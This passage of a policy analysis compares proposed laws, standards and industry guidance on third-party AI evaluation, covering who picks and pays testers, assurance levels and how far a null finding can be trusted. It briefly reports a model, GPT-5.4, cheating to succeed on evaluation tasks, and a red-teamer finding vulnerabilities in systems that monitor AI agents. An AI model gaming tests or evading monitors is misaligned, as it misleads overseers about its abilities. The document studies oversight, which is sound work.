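California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have had the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Developers could choose to seek a certificate and use it as a defence if someone harmed by the model sued them. The attorney general could withdraw a body's designation if it lost its independence from the industry or if a model it had certified caused significant harm.

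This proposal would have made a false certificate costly for the body that issued it. But the legal defence would have made certificates much more valuable to developers. If a certificate saved a company $50 million in expected damages, a lenient certifier would be worth up to $50 million to it, and certifiers that needed clients could compete by being lenient. A false certificate could also leave people harmed by the model with less compensation.

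Another Californian proposal from 2025, AB 1405, would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. An auditor that had wrongly cleared one client might then have found it harder to win the next, if someone discovered the mistake and later clients cared about it. A developer looking for a lenient auditor could also have used the same record to find one.

The White House accord of September 2026 is much less specific because it left the terms of outside evaluation to negotiation. It is also voluntary, so a company that arranged a weak test would not break any law.

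### What evaluators ask of themselves

AEF-1, "Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations", is a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. It places duties on the evaluators that adopt it. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, has published a list of how it applies each part.

SecureBio asks for a version of the model close to the one the developer will release, and for another without safety filters or safety training. If it believes its access was insufficient, it says so in its public report. The standard cannot force a developer to grant access, so SecureBio still had only four days with Astra before release. But a reader who knows this can give the result less weight.

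SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and refuses money from others. It discloses which arrangement applies and never accepts payment that depends on the result. It controls its own analysis and text. Developers may flag confidential information for removal but may not cut unfavourable findings, and SecureBio says whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions. It also keeps some test tasks private and compares results on them with results on shared tasks, which can reveal whether a developer has prepared a model for the test.

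SecureBio publishes a correction if it finds an error or changes its mind. This helps readers if the evaluator is honest, but an evaluator that wanted to hide a mistake could choose not to publish a correction. Under these practices, nobody outside SecureBio checks its findings of nothing or penalises it for false ones.

### What the four assurance levels let an outsider conclude

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that describe how much confidence an audit deserves. The auditor takes less on trust at each higher level.

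- At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mainly examines a particular system. An outsider who reads a null can conclude that the auditor found no danger in that system, provided that the company's information was accurate. The null is little evidence about the company's other models or its internal use of AI.
- At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements, and assesses risk across the company as a whole. A null can then lower the outsider's estimate for the whole company, but the company could still have misled the auditor.
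- At AAL-3, the auditor takes fewer assumptions for granted and looks at a wider range of systems and processes. A null is therefore less likely to result from the company steering the auditor away from a problem, but an outsider still cannot exclude a serious deception.
- At AAL-4, the auditor can rule out materially significant deception by the company. The main reason left to doubt a null is that the auditor may have missed the danger.

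Deception can make a large difference to how much a finding of nothing lowers the probability of danger. The levels do not come with percentages, so the ones in this example are invented. Suppose the probability of danger is 30% before the test, and an auditor would find 90% of dangers if the company told the truth and none if the company hid them. If a company with a dangerous model would hide the danger 30% of the time, a finding of nothing lowers the probability to 14%. If the company would hide it 10% of the time, the probability falls to 8%, and if deception is impossible, it falls to 4%.

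A high AAL does not guarantee a skilled auditor. If an AAL-4 audit detected only half of the dangers present, the probability of danger after it found nothing would still be 18%, which is higher than an AAL-2 audit of a fairly honest company might leave. At any level, outsiders would still need a measure of how well the auditor finds flaws, such as its score on planted ones, to judge how far to trust a finding of nothing.

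*Frontier AI Auditing* puts the best current audits at only AAL-1 and recommends that the leading developers aim for AAL-2 soon. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4. For now, an outside audit that finds nothing, even one signed by many auditors, can't rule out serious deception by the company.

The proposal also says that each finding should list the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them stops being true, for example because the developer has changed the model. This would prevent developers from citing an old finding of nothing as evidence about a model that has since changed. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke the accreditation of auditors who do poor work, modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

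### Guidance from the developers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how members of this industry body use outside assessors. It presents these as current and emerging practices, not as standards. According to the report, developers decide when to bring in assessors and how deep the assessment should go, and should give assessors only the information they need.

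Some of these assessments can make a finding of nothing much more believable than others can. In what the Forum calls confirmation, an assessor reruns the developer's tests or reviews its reasoning. This can expose a coding error or an exaggerated claim, but an exact rerun will miss any danger that the original test could not detect. What the Forum calls a robustness assessment applies different methods, including red teaming. A finding of nothing from this kind of assessment adds more, but the Forum also allows sufficiently independent employees to do some of this work, so a reader should check whether the assessors came from outside the developer.

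OpenAI's May 2026 playbook is more useful for interpreting a finding of nothing. It says that evaluators who claim a safeguard resists experts should test the strongest credible attack an expert could mount within a stated budget. If they try only simple prompts and find nothing, they can claim only that the safeguard resists simple prompts. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* similarly distinguishes tests that represent typical users from those that represent specialists or malicious users.

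The playbook does not cover who should pick or pay evaluators, who may publish, or what should follow a finding of nothing that proves wrong. It also leaves open how outsiders should test for misalignment. OpenAI asks evaluators of a model's capabilities to run at least a baseline test with its programming tool, Codex. This may bring out abilities that a simpler setup would miss, but it also gives OpenAI some influence over the method.

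### The choice that most rules leave to the developer

The table compares the instruments. "Not set" means that the instrument leaves the matter open.

| Instrument | Who picks the tester | Who pays | Access | Who may publish | After a false null |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Developer | Not set | Appropriate access, in general terms | Developer reports to the AI Office, with at most a summary for the public | No penalty for the tester |
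| Illinois act | Developer | Developer, whatever the result | All materials reasonably necessary for a compliance audit | Developer, with redactions explained | Possible fine for the developer, none for the auditor |
| White House accord | Not set | Not set | Not set | Not set | Not set |
| AEF-1, as SecureBio applies it | Not set | Developer or other funders, disclosed and whatever the result | Evaluator discloses any shortfall | Evaluator, after removing secrets | Evaluator corrects its own report |
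| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Standard terms to prevent shopping for auditors | Calls for alternatives to payment by the developer | Grows with the assurance level | Auditor and developer, in redacted form | Proposed oversight body could revoke accreditation |
| Frontier Model Forum | Developer | Not set | Minimum necessary | Not set | Not set |
| OpenAI's playbook | Not set | Not set | Model's reasoning, where a test needs it | Not set | Not set |

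Most of these laws and standards let the developer choose the tester, either expressly or by naming nobody else. They regulate pay more closely, but a ban on result-based fees does not stop a developer from rewarding a lenient tester with another contract. The lack of a penalty for missing a problem adds to the incentive to be lenient. Under the Illinois act, an auditor that overlooks a problem may keep its client for another year and faces no fine if somebody discovers the problem later.

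Illinois could close part of this gap by building on the fees that the act already requires the state to collect from large frontier developers to cover the cost of administering it. If lawmakers let the state agency use such fees to choose and pay auditors, the arrangement would resemble the common fund that Koivula and Tlaie propose, except that developers could not withdraw.

### Voluntary terms and binding ones

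Voluntary testing can start sooner than legally required audits. In March 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, according to Charnock and colleagues. Illinois will not require its first audits until 2028, and Anthropic will probably have replaced the systems METR tested by then.

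Developers may also share more when they keep some control. A company that fears a leak or a lawsuit could answer a legal demand as narrowly as the law allows. Under a voluntary agreement, the same company might let an evaluator talk to engineers and investigate unexpected results, which would improve the search.

The methods are also too immature for a law to prescribe in detail. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reports that NIST, the US standards agency, was still asking for comments on a framework for AI evaluations in August 2026. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) offers guidance to third-party evaluators but does not cover red teaming. Results can change greatly with the method, so a law that fixed one procedure could require testers to report a wrong result. OpenAI's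 playbook reports that METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours, then lowered the estimate to about six hours after removing successes that the model had achieved by cheating.

This is a good argument against writing test methods into law, but a weaker one against binding rules on independence. A legislature can bar developers from choosing their own red team, or allow the team to publish what it finds, without knowing the best way to red-team a model.

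Binding rules also cover developers that would rather not be tested. Suppose developers have some idea which of their models are dangerous, and volunteer 80% of the safe ones but only 40% of the dangerous ones for a thorough test. If the test detects 90% of the dangerous models it is given, the voluntary system catches 36% of all dangerous models. A less thorough test that detects only half of them would catch more, 50%, if it were compulsory for every model.

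| System | Share of dangerous models caught | Probability of danger after a null | Probability of danger if untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary, thorough test | 36% | 2% | 56% |
| Compulsory, weaker test | 50% | 18% | No untested models |

A particular finding of nothing is easier to trust under the voluntary system, because a developer's willingness to be tested is itself reassuring. The compulsory system is better at keeping dangerous models off the market, unless compulsion reduces search power below 36%. That could happen if audits became the checkbox exercise that *Frontier AI Auditing* warns about.

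A law can also make voluntary promises enforceable. Under the Illinois act, the state can fine a large developer for failing to follow its own framework. If a company's framework promised that its red-team evaluators could publish any finding after removing secrets, the state could fine the company for blocking one. Companies may respond by promising less, because it is hard to prove that a company broke a promise to test "as appropriate". Lawmakers could prevent this by setting minimum terms for every framework.

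Charnock and colleagues suggest terms that could serve as such a minimum for embedded evaluators. A developer would give evaluators any access they requested or tell them its specific reason for refusing. Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every three months, and the developer would then publish which recommendations it planned to adopt. The terms could be voluntary at first, while both sides learn what works. Charnock and colleagues point out that on-site inspection is already common in nuclear power, banking and food production, where companies also have secrets to protect.
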